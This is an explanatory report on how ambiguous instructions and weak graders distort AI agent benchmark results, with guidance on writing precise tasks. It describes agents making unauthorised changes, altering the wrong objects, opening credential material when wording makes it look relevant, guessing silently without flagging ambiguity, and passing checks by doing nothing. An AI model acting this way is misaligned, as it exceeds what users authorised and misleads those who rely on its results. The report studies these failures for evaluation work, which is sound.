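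If the tests rejected 24% of every model's correct patches, even a perfect model would score only 76%. The best score was 80.3%, so that rate can't have applied to the best model on the full benchmark. The 30 tasks may have been unusually faulty, or the judge may have counted some incorrect patches as correct. A model that has memorized the published fix may also write patches that match it, so the tests would reject fewer of them.

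### What maintainers would merge

Even a thorough set of tests covers only part of what maintainers, the people who run a software project, want from a patch. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the benchmark's results with maintainers' judgments. METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 patches by AI models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

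The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted 68% of them. To adjust for inconsistent reviewing, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After the adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points below the automatic ones on average. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

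The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't resolve the issue or broke other code, so passing them was a grading error. They rejected others that worked but were verbose or ignored the project's style. Passing these is correct if the score is meant to count working fixes, but a score that includes them overstates the share of issues an agent can close without help.

The instructions don't ask for code that a maintainer would merge, and a new human contributor would normally get comments and revise the code. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, and expects better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

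The maintainers also looked at patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch on only one. With so small a sample, the true share could be as high as 19%, at a 95% confidence level. OpenAI reported many false rejections, but it had selected tasks that models repeatedly failed. The maintainers' standard was also stricter, since a patch that does what the issue asks can still be unfit to merge.

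### Ambiguous instructions in OSWorld

The same problems appear when an agent uses ordinary office software. OSWorld gives a model a Linux computer and 361 tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. A program then checks the final state of the machine. Epoch AI reviewed every task and found serious errors in about 10%, as well as many moderately ambiguous instructions.

One instruction begins, "Align the first textbox on slide 3 to the right", then calls for centre alignment on slide 4 and left alignment on slide 5. The model could align the text inside the box or move the box itself. On two of the slides, the box belongs to a group, so "the first textbox" could mean either the top box or the whole group. The correct answer under the check is to align only the text in the top box. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers considered this the best guess, but the other thought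 the instruction was too ambiguous to use.

A model can fail this task even if it knows how to make all of those changes. Epoch AI's reviewers also found that people who knew the usual conventions for slides or code were less likely to find an instruction hopelessly ambiguous. The score therefore measures familiarity with office conventions as well as the ability to operate a computer.

In another task, a user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big and asks the model to "zoom out a little bit". The sheet opens at 260%, and the check only requires the final zoom to be lower, so 10% passes even though the spreadsheet would be unreadable. A check that accepted anything from 100% to 240%, for example, would allow many reasonable readings of "a little bit" and still reject 10%.

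A third task has the opposite fault. It asks for rental cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of the next month, but the check also requires noon on both days, which the instruction doesn't mention. Other tasks don't clearly ask for an action. One user explains that the browser keeps opening an unwanted website and asks, "What should I do?" Good advice would answer the question, but a model passes the check only if it changes the setting.

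Ambiguous tasks are difficult to count. Epoch AI infers from people's 72% score on the original version of OSWorld that ambiguity affects no more than 28% of the tasks. That limit is too low if people sometimes guessed the intended reading correctly, as one of the reviewers did with the text boxes. OSWorld's developers revised most of the instructions in July 2025 and another 10% afterwards, so higher scores since then may partly reflect clearer wording.

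### Changes the user didn't ask for

OSWorld's checks generally don't penalise an agent for how it reaches the required state, so an agent that makes an extra change along the way can still pass. In software, extra changes are a common source of mistakes. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that 36.4% of the patches it found to be certainly incorrect were wrong because of faulty changes made in addition to the main fix.

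*Task Success Is Not Enough* (October 2026) measured unauthorised changes made by agents doing office work. Its benchmark has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task specifies a goal and a list of the changes the user has authorised. A program extracts every successful change from the record of the agent's actions and compares it with that list. The only unlisted changes it allows are minor bookkeeping, such as marking an answered email as read.

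In one task, a user asks the agent to respond to a client's urgent complaint about a technical fault. The only authorised change is a reply to that email, but four of the eleven models tested also commented on an open ticket about the same fault. A check that looked only for the reply would pass them.

On the 156 tasks with clear instructions, agents reached the goal in 1,477 runs. In 60 of those runs (4.1%), they also made at least one unauthorised change. Counting these runs as failures would lower the success rate from 86.1% to 82.6%.

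The study also reports a higher figure of 12.8% for all 201 tasks, which include 45 with deliberately ambiguous requests. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two with that subject. The agent is supposed to ask which one, as its general instructions tell it to do when a request is ambiguous. Agents made a change without asking in 38.8% of the runs on such tasks. But these tasks have no goal to check, so the program counts every run as having reached its goal. The 4.1% is therefore the better estimate of how often real success comes with an unauthorised change.

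Even the 4.1% rate depends on which changes the researchers counted as unauthorised. Nobody told the agents not to comment on the ticket, and some employers might welcome the comment. Three people who hadn't written the study judged 106 possible changes without knowing how the program had classified them. They reached no clear majority on 28. They agreed with the program on 72 of the other 78, and considered the remaining six authorised although the program had flagged them. The true rate may therefore be somewhat lower.

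Models with similar success rates differed widely in how often they made unauthorised changes. Over all 201 tasks, GPT-5.4 reached the goal in 88.1% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 87.6%, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. Both are older models now. Three models repeated 115 of the tasks with an added instruction to ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named. The share of runs with unauthorised changes fell by 52% to 71%, while the success rate fell by 13 to 17 points, partly because an agent that stops to ask hasn't yet finished the task.

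## Experiments that change only the instructions

Clear and vague tasks usually differ in more than their wording, so comparing a model's scores on them doesn't show how much the wording matters. A controlled experiment gives a model the same task twice with different instructions, keeping the files and grading method the same. GDPval's test with shortened prompts was a small example. At least six larger experiments appeared in 2026, and in all of them agents given less information did worse when judged by what the task's author had originally wanted.

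### Finished work that breaks an unstated rule

The largest of the six comes from Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*. They adapted 48 practical tasks from two existing benchmarks, such as setting folder permissions, transcribing audio and summarising access logs. For each task they prepared a full instruction and six weaker ones, each of which makes one kind of information ambiguous or leaves it out:

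- The goal is the result the agent has to produce.
- The context is what the agent needs in order to produce it, such as which data source to use.
- The constraints are limits on what the agent may do, such as which files it must not open.

In one task, the full instruction is to give the number of lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal begins, "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file." The version with a missing goal includes the file's name and some restrictions but no request.

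A program scored every run for completion and compliance. A run is complete if the agent produced the required result and took the required steps. It is compliant if the agent's recorded actions broke none of the constraints in the full instruction, including any that the agent never saw. A run succeeds if it is both complete and compliant. Five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, each ran in four harnesses, with three runs per task and condition, for a total of 20,160 runs (48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3).

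| Instruction | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Without a clear goal, agents seldom finished the task but also rarely broke a rule. Unclear context had a similar effect. It also led them to use an average of 66,600 more tokens (the units of text that models process) per run than with the full instruction, probably because they had to search through several possible data sources.

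On average across the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear constraints, by contrast, lowered completion by only 2.1 points compared with the full instruction, but lowered compliance by 73.0 points. A benchmark that checked only completion would miss most of these failures. With missing constraints, the score would be 77.5%, slightly higher than with the full instruction, even though none of the 2,880 runs succeeded.

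The false-acceptance rate of such a check is about 2% with the full instruction (0.5 of 23.5). It rises to 58% with ambiguous constraints (38.6 of 66.3) and to 77.5% with missing ones. The check is the same in all three cases, so testers who measure its rate on well-worded tasks can greatly underestimate the rate on vaguely worded ones.

The 0% success rate partly reflects how Huang and colleagues wrote the instructions. In a meeting-scheduling task, the full instruction forbids the agent from opening a "validation packet", and the description of the tool that opens it warns that the packet exposes protected credentials. The version with missing constraints drops both the ban and the warning, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the packet is following its instructions, so marking it as a failure is a false rejection. The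 guidelines for writing these versions allowed similar invitations in other tasks.

The version with ambiguous constraints is somewhat fairer, because it still forbids the agent from retrieving "clearly" secret material. But the tool's description now presents the packet as necessary for the agent's final submission. The experiment shows that agents readily open restricted material when the wording makes it look relevant. It is weaker evidence that they would break a rule they should infer from common sense alone.

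Each of the six weaker instructions lowered success on at least 45 of the 48 tasks, so a few unusual tasks don't explain the overall pattern. Agents had only five minutes per run, but excluding the runs that hit this limit did not change the main comparisons.

The models' ranking changed with the instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna had the highest success rates with full instructions, but they came fourth and fifth of the five models when Huang and colleagues averaged results across the six conditions with weaker instructions. A leaderboard based on complete instructions may therefore be a poor guide for people who often give incomplete ones.

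### Guessing which object the user meant

An agent can know which action to take and still apply it to the wrong target. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* with 69 kinds of tasks in DevOps (building, releasing and running software). The tasks include deleting old branches (separate lines of work in a repository) and undoing a faulty release. Each is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documented behaviour.

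The UnderSpecBench benchmark varies how clearly the instruction states the action (four levels), how precisely it identifies the object (four levels), and how much damage a mistake could do (two levels). This gives 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in total. A program compares the system before and after each run. The run is a "safe success" if the agent made the intended change and no others.

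Precision about the object mattered most. When the instruction fully identified the object, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were safe successes. At the vaguest level, where a phrase such as "the old one" could fit several objects, the share fell to 8.6%, and agents changed a wrong object in 75.1% of those runs. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, lowering safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents were almost as likely to act when the potential damage was high (64.0% of runs) as when it was low (65.5%).

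The experiment covered five combinations of model and harness, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4. Depending on the combination, the agent changed a wrong object or did more than the task required in 27% to 46% of all runs, and in 56% to 68% of the runs in which it acted. The paper's abstract gives the higher range as a share of all runs, but its results table doesn't support that.

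DeepSeek-V4 had the highest rates of both safe success (36.8%) and overstepping (46.3%) because it acted in 83.0% of its runs. A check that passed any run with a plausible action would have given it a score of 83%.

At the vaguest level, the wording doesn't identify the object, so a safe success is largely luck. Ji and colleagues also turned off the usual confirmation requests, which in many workplaces would give a person a chance to stop a mistake. The rates are therefore not estimates of how often agents damage real systems.

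A wrong guess is easier to overlook in data science, where the result can be a file that works perfectly. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026) uses 112 tasks in which an agent builds a model to make predictions from data. In 51 of them, the researchers hid which quantity to predict. In a task about demand for shared bikes, the original instruction was to predict "count", a column in the data. The researchers renamed that column "val_1", added a decoy called "val_2", and asked the agent to predict "value". The decoy contains the same values in a different order, and in most tasks it is about as easy to predict as the real column, so the data doesn't reveal which column is meant.

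Five models, ranging from GPT-5.4 Nano to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the wrong quantity in 39% to 63% of runs. Guessing between two equally plausible columns would be wrong about 50% of the time, so these error rates are little evidence of the agents' skill. More importantly, the agents flagged the ambiguity in their final answers in no more than 4% of runs, so the user would have received a working model, almost always without a warning that the agent had guessed.

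In the other 61 tasks, Stoisser and colleagues removed the description of how they would score the predictions. An agent identifying cacti in aerial photographs, for example, was no longer told whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers. Between 16% and 62% of runs ended in what the study calls silent failure. In some, the agent optimised its predictions for a different scoring method. In others, it did no real modelling and submitted roughly the same prediction for every case.

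The missing information can't explain all of these failures. When agents could ask how their work would be scored, silent failures still made up 5% to 46% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted work with no real modelling in 33% of runs whether or not it could ask. The vague wording most clearly affected how often agents used a different scoring method, which fell from 5–18% of runs to 3% or less when they could ask.

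### Deleting details and adding them back

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a model to split instructions into details and estimate how essential each one was and how easily an agent could guess it. They then deleted one or two details at a time and had agents attempt the tasks with the shortened instructions. The resulting benchmark has 285 versions of tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the tool-use benchmark MCP-Atlas and the simulated workplace TheAgentCompany.

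On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all 100 original tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 47 of the 100 shortened ones. Much of this drop came from how the team selected the tasks. They used only tasks that Opus 4.5 and two other models had already solved, and half of the shortened versions were ones that agents had failed in every trial run. The result shows that removing a detail can make a model fail a task it could otherwise solve, but not how often this happens.

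Pu and colleagues also discarded deletions that created a different but valid task. For example, shortening "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" to "Find me all users" leaves nothing visibly missing, and an agent that lists every user has followed the instruction. Discarding these cases makes sense in a study of whether agents notice missing information, but it also removes the cases in which vague wording leads to an easier task and a lax check might count completing that task as a success.

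*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, from April 2026, took the opposite approach and added details to the instructions for OSWorld's 361 tasks. GPT-5 read the code of each check and added, in natural language, any requirements that the instruction didn't mention. Three models then attempted every task three times with each version of the instruction.

| Model | One run: original → clarified | All three runs: original → clarified |
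|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% → 68.1% | 45.4% → 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% → 73.1% | 61.2% → 67.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% → 55.5% | 35.7% → 38.2% |

Kimi's gain on the stricter measure could be due to chance, but the other two models became clearly more consistent. Many of the original failures came from reasonable readings of the instructions. When asked to "Make Times New Roman the default Font", GPT-5 changed the default for the open document, but the check tested for a change to the program's settings. When asked to add a "note" to a slide, Kimi added a comment, but the check tested for speaker notes.

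Matching an instruction to its check helps the user only if the check is right. In one task, a user wanted the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen. Because of a programming error, the check accepted only three addresses, so GPT-5 rewrote the instruction to ask for three. Successful runs rose from zero out of three to three out of three, but a user who needed five addresses would be worse off.

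Added details can also make a task easier. One rewritten instruction gave the web address of a forum thread that the agent was supposed to find. The researchers corrected 25 of the 361 rewrites by hand, 20 that had made the task impossible and five that had made it trivial. They looked for such problems where success had changed sharply, so some smaller hints probably remain.

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* measured the effect of similar hints in programming. On 131 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 91 when the instructions disclosed an average of 1.2 names from the reference solution and its tests. In versions that disclosed more names, up to an average of 17.2, it solved 92 to 95. The model attempted each task only once per version, so a difference of one to four tasks could easily be chance, and most of the extra names apparently weren't needed.

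Benchmark task descriptions may give agents more help than the requests people actually write. *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025) argued that formal issue descriptions make coding agents look better than they are in everyday use. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the content and the style of the requests separately.

Kim and colleagues first examined 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents. In 88% of them, the developer described only the problem or the desired feature, sometimes adding a few facts such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro were that sparse. The researchers then rewrote 381 tasks from these benchmarks to resemble real requests, but kept the tests and reference solutions.

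The success rates of the seven models tested were an average of 6.4 percentage points lower with the realistic requests, with drops ranging from 4.0 to 8.0 points. The average drop was larger for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for new features (3.7 points). Style made little difference. Describing how the program should behave raised success on bug fixes by 8 points, and explaining the reason for a new feature raised success by up to 7 points. Steps for reproducing a bug and details of the user's computer had no measurable effect.

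An agent can often reproduce a bug by running the program, but it may not be able to tell from the code what the user wants to happen instead. The hidden tests check for that behaviour, so part of the drop probably comes from reasonable fixes that failed the tests. The study also used only the first request of each session, although a real user can correct an agent that goes wrong. None of the seven models was among the strongest available at the time, and stronger ones might infer more from the code.

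### What changes when the model can ask

In most benchmarks, an agent that asks a sensible question fails because nobody answers. AM-Bench, for example, counts a run as incomplete if it ends with the agent asking what to produce. To reward good questions, a benchmark needs a person or a program that can answer them. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), LHAW and Ambig-DS are tests of this kind.

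In LHAW, another model plays the user. It has the original instruction but answers only questions about the deleted details, and otherwise tells the agent to use its own judgement. The table shows the share of tasks that models solved at least once in three attempts.

| Benchmark and model | Full instruction | Details deleted | Deleted, questions allowed | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
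| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

Being able to ask questions helps an agent only if it asks them. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked often and gained 22 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and gained nothing. GPT-5.2's 91% doesn't mean that the shortened instructions were better than the originals, because the 100 shortened versions came from 75 tasks and some tasks count more than once.

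Ambig-DS lets the agent ask one question of up to 50 words before it starts modelling. On the tasks with a hidden quantity, allowing a question reduced wrong choices from 39–63% of runs to 2–24%. GPT-5.4's average score rose from 0.32 to 0.52, compared with 0.61 when it had the full instruction. A truthful answer was always available, which real colleagues can't guarantee.

Agents can ask only about gaps they detect, and a missing constraint is harder to detect than a missing goal because the remaining instruction gives no sign that a rule was deleted. Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of questions by replacing the result of each run in which the agent asked one with the average result for the same task, model and harness under the full instruction. The estimated success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when constraints were missing,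 which implies that agents asked questions in roughly 4% of the runs with missing constraints.

The estimate is optimistic because it assumes a complete answer and ignores any rule the agent broke before asking, but it helps explain an apparent conflict between two studies. In AM-Bench, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did. Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase such as "the file" can be worse than a deletion, because agents guess confidently instead of noticing the gap. Nobody answered questions in AM-Bench, so noticing a gap brought no benefit. Once the estimate allows for answers, agents succeed more often when goals are missing (36.6%) than when they are ambiguous (31.6%).

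The harness also affects how often a model asks questions. Ji and colleagues found that Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but in only 10.5% in the OpenCode harness, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. They suspect that the Codex harness makes asking easier, but they didn't test this.

Stoisser and colleagues also gave agents the fully specified versions of the tasks to count needless questions, because an agent that asked about everything would score very well on a test made up only of vague tasks. They report how often an agent asks on the ambiguous versions and how often it asks on the full ones. With a prompt that discouraged unnecessary questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the ideal on the hidden-quantity tasks, asking on 94% of the ambiguous versions and none of the full ones.

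The same approach failed on the tasks with a hidden scoring method. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on none of the ambiguous versions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked on 5% of them. A more permissive prompt produced more useful questions but also many needless ones. On the fully specified hidden-quantity tasks, 88% of Haiku's questions were about style. No model managed both kinds of task well with either prompt.

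Pu and colleagues instead divide the score improvement by the number of questions the agent asks. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 gained 0.07 points per question and Sonnet gained 0.17. This measure can make an agent that asks too few questions look good. On TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question, but it asked questions in only 18% of runs and improved by 4.8 points, compared with 6.5 for GPT-5.2.

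How many questions a model can reasonably ask also depends on how much time the user has. When the prompt described the user as waiting to help, Sonnet asked 266 questions in 300 runs, and its average progress on the tasks rose by 25.6 points. When the prompt described the user as a busy executive, Sonnet asked 124 questions, and its average progress rose by 16.7 points, about two-thirds as much.

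### Why vague wording lowered success but can still raise a score

None of the six experiments rewrote the check to suit the vaguer instruction, so a response still had to match the intention behind the full version, which the agent could no longer read. These experiments therefore mostly combine loose wording with a strict check, the case in the earlier four-way comparison where scores tend to be too low.

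A check that accepts any reasonable reading of a task counts every run that completes the task under the agent's chosen reading, while a check that enforces the task author's intention counts only the completed runs that also fit that intention. With ambiguous constraints in AM-Bench, agents completed the task in 72.3% of runs, but only 33.7% of all runs also fit the author's intention, or about 47% of the completed ones. The same runs would score more than twice as high if the check ignored the constraints.

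Vague wording nearly always lowers q, because some agents choose another reading. The choice of tasks made this result even more likely. Pu and colleagues filled much of their benchmark with deletions that had caused failures, and Stoisser and colleagues kept only ambiguities that should affect how a competent person does the work. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which omissions matter and how agents fail than of how much harm vague wording does in general.

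Outside such experiments, the person who forgets to state a requirement may also forget to check it. The score then depends on c, which can rise when an instruction leaves out a rule that made the work harder. In AM-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol completed 5.7 to 6.9 percentage points more of their runs when the instruction omitted the constraints. A benchmark that checked only completion would have recorded this as an improvement, although both models' success rates fell to zero.

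## How to write a precise task specification

When a requirement is missing from both the instruction and the check, the results do not reveal the gap. Authors have the best chance of finding it before release, while they are still deciding what the task is for. A sound procedure is to decide what claim the score should support, write the instruction and the checks together, and then test the finished task on people and on simple programs.

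### From a claim to a first draft

Testers should first decide why they are running an evaluation, then define exactly what it measures and what it leaves out, according to *Best Practice* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The Network also advises testers to decide separately whether to automate grading, because automation favours what a machine can score easily. Bean and colleagues likewise recommend measuring only the phenomenon being evaluated.

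Suppose a small online shop wants to know whether an agent can prepare its monthly sales figure. The task might test the claim that the agent can calculate monthly sales from the shop's records, under the shop's accounting rules, without altering the records. An agent that alters the records fails, but it shouldn't fail for choosing an unexpected file name unless the instruction specifies one.

The author's first draft of the instruction is "Work out our March sales from orders.csv and save the result." The file contains five orders.

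| Order | Placed | Paid | Amount with 20% VAT | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 February | 2 March | €120 | completed |
| 2 | 5 March | 5 March | €240 | completed |
| 3 | 12 March | 12 March | €60 | cancelled |
| 4 | 20 March | 21 March | €360 | completed |
| 5 | 31 March | 1 April | €180 | completed |

An order could count toward the month the customer placed it or the month they paid. The total could include or exclude the cancelled order, and it could include or exclude VAT, a sales tax that the shop passes on to the government. These choices give eight readings, with totals from €600 to €840. The shop wants orders placed in March, without the cancelled one and without VAT. Orders 2, 4 and 5 meet those conditions, and they total €780 with VAT or €650 without it.

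### What the instruction has to settle

Seven questions cover most of what an agent needs to know about a practical task.

| Question | Answer for the sales task |
|---|---|
| What is the deliverable? | One figure, the shop's sales for March |
| What are the inputs? | orders.csv |
| Which actions may the agent take? | Create one file and change nothing else |
| Which conventions apply? | Date of order, no cancelled orders, no VAT |
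| How exact must the result be? | To the nearest cent |
| What format should it have? | A number alone in march_sales.txt |
| When is the work finished? | When the agent has saved the file |

The rewritten instruction answers all seven:

> Calculate our March sales from orders.csv. Count orders placed from 1 to 31 March inclusive, whatever the payment date, and leave out cancelled orders. The amounts include 20% VAT. Give the total without VAT, in euros, to the nearest cent. Save the number, with no other text, in a new file called march_sales.txt in the same folder. Don't change any other file. You have finished when you have saved the new file.

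The author now lists every requirement beside the check that enforces it.

| Requirement | Check |
|---|---|
| Correct orders, without VAT, to the nearest cent | The number is within half a cent of 650 |
| A number alone in march_sales.txt | The file exists and contains one number and nothing else |
| No changes to other files | Every other file in the folder is the same as before |

A check with no matching requirement may reject good work, as hidden tests for a pylint issue did when they required a function name the issue never mentioned. The task author can state the requirement, drop the check, or show that a competent person would infer the requirement from the task's materials. If a requirement has no check, the grader will accept work that ignores it, so the task author should add a check or state that the score doesn't cover it.

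Adding a prohibition to the instruction works only if the grader rejects work that breaks it. NIST, the US standards agency, argues that a score loses validity when a solution goes against the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no explicit rule. It adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair to models that follow the intent.

### Which outputs change verdict

The first draft's check searched march_sales.txt for the characters "650.00". The next table compares that draft with the rewritten task.

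| What the agent leaves behind | First draft | Rewritten task |
|---|---|---|
| 650.00 in march_sales.txt | pass | pass |
| 650 in march_sales.txt | fail | pass |
| "600.00 or 650.00" in march_sales.txt | pass | fail |
| 650.00 in march_sales.txt, but the cancelled order deleted from orders.csv | pass | fail |
| 780.00 in march_sales.txt | fail | fail |
| 650.00 in results.txt | fail | fail |

Three verdicts change, all because of the new checks. The old check wrongly rejected "650" and wrongly accepted both the hedged answer and the agent that deleted a record.

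The last two outputs fail under both versions of the task. With the first draft, both failures were false rejections, because €780 was the right total under a reasonable reading of the task and the agent had no way to know the file name. With the new wording, both outputs violate a stated requirement. Testers have to run the models again to measure the effect of the new wording, because a model that saved 780.00 before may now save 650.00, and regrading old responses with the new checks would miss that change.

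### Trials before release

The first trial tests the wording. Two experts who haven't seen the checks or the reference solution each write down, in their own words, what the agent must deliver, what it may do and which results would be wrong. The task author compares both versions with the intended meaning. Asking the experts whether the instruction is clear works less well, because someone who has thought of only one interpretation will say yes.

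Having two experts restate the instruction can still miss ambiguities. If 30% of experts would read it differently from the author, the chance that both read it the author's way is 0.7², or 49%. With five experts, the chance falls to 17%. Two experts are enough to catch glaring problems, but a task that many people will rely on needs more, preferably including someone from a neighbouring field.

In the second trial, a reference solution must pass in the environment the models will use. Passing shows that the task is possible, but it is weak evidence that the task is fair if the author wrote the tests around that solution. The trial is also worth repeating after release. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's browser section had broken because live websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. Running the reference solutions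 every month would have revealed the broken tasks.

Valid alternative solutions should pass too. Zhu and colleagues cite a task from BIRD, the database benchmark, that asks for the name, independence year and surface area of the country with the smallest population. One reasonable query returns every country tied for the smallest population, and another returns only one of them. BIRD compares query results, so it rejects one of these queries when there is a tie. Adding "list all countries that tie" to the task would remove the ambiguity.

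Finally, the author submits work that should fail, first an empty response, then plausible mistakes. For the sales task, a natural mistake is to add up everything customers paid in March, including the cancelled order. Without VAT, that gives €100 + €200 + €50 + €300 = €650, which is also the correct total. The wrong method passes because two errors cancel out. Changing the cancelled order from €60 to €90 raises the wrong total to €675 without changing the correct one. All eight readings then give different totals.

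Such coincidences also happen in real tasks. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026), a guide from the AI company Hugging Face, describes a task on graphene, a form of carbon. The agent has to fit curves to the peaks in a spectrum and calculate a ratio that indicates defects in the material. According to a Korean summary of the guide, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a script that only read the heights of the peaks got the expected ratio on all eight spectra. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given the script full marks, so the guide adds checks on the fitted values for each peak.

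Test inputs also need to be varied enough to expose incorrect programs. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a function that returns positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If all the test inputs are negative, a program that always returns zero will pass. The tests in KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics chips, used random numbers as inputs but didn't vary the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

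The records of a few trial runs show whether models fail for the intended reason. In the graphene task, 11 of the 13 failures by the model gpt-oss-120b came from a missing results file, and only two from a bad fit. From the score alone, the model would have seemed poor at fitting curves. The Network also recommends starting with small runs and reading transcripts, partly to find instructions that models have misread. In *How to Create a Benchmark*, Steunebrink (2026) recommends checking scoring rubrics through pilots with human judges and control submissions.

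An author who rewords tasks after seeing how models did on them can end up adjusting the wording until a favoured model passes. The Network therefore advises testers to adjust prompts on one set of tasks and report scores on another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using two to five tasks for exploration, then 70–80% of the tasks for adjusting the prompt and 20–30% for the final score.

That works for a prompt shared by all the tasks, but it can't fix a sentence that appears in only one task. For those fixes, it is safer to let experts decide what the instruction should say without knowing which models would benefit.

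### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Many of these tests appear in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025. They drew on 17 widely used agent benchmarks, earlier reports of faults, and their own experience of building benchmarks. The checklist's 43 items cover task validity (10), outcome validity (20) and reporting (13).

A task is valid if an agent can solve it if and only if the agent has the ability in question. Shortcuts break this condition in one direction and impossible tasks in the other. The ten items ask authors to:

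- specify the versions of any tools, keep outside services available, and stop the test if a service fails;
- clear away anything left over from earlier runs, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and freeze the environment at release;
- verify the reference answers and the task set-up, and provide a program that solves the task automatically;
- investigate odd results in trial runs, such as agents that fail easy tasks or solve only hard ones.

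Outcome validity means that a pass really indicates success. The items depend on how the benchmark checks results.

| Kind of check | What the author should ensure |
|---|---|
| Matching text | Equivalent wording and extra words don't matter, and an agent can't pass by guessing, listing every answer or putting "not" before the right one |
| AI judge | Evidence shows that the judge is accurate, consistent and in agreement with people, and it is hard to manipulate |
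| Running code | Someone has verified the tests and measured their coverage, they include unusual inputs, and they give the same result every time |
| Comparing the final state | Every state that success could produce passes, unwanted changes fail, and a trivial change can't match by luck |
| Matching the answer to a reasoning problem | The instruction states the format, and guessing rarely works |
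| Measuring quality | An agent can't raise the measure without doing the work |

The best-known failure is in τ-bench, where an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. It passed airline tasks in which the agent was supposed to refuse a request, because refusing and doing nothing both leave the database unchanged. Some tasks also required a short piece of text in the response, such as "4", so another agent that printed all the data passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. Repeating the tasks would not expose the do-nothing agent, because it behaves the same way every time and would still score 38% on the airline tasks when several attempts are combined.

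A better check for a refusal would also require the agent to look up the booking and tell the customer why the ticket can't be changed. The task author would then have to request an explanation in the instruction or show that any competent customer-service worker would give one.

Zhu and colleagues present the do-nothing agent as a failure of task validity, but their scoring sheet gives τ-bench full marks for task validity and deducts the points under outcome validity. How the problem is fixed matters more than how it is classified. A benchmark author could remove the impossible requests or strengthen the check, but only strengthening the check keeps the ability to refuse in the test.

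Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. All ten had gaps in their reporting, and eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design or implementation. The team also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in websites. In one type of attack, the agent had to make a database pause, but the check only looked for the pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass even if the database never carried out the command. This flaw inflated the results by 32.5 points.

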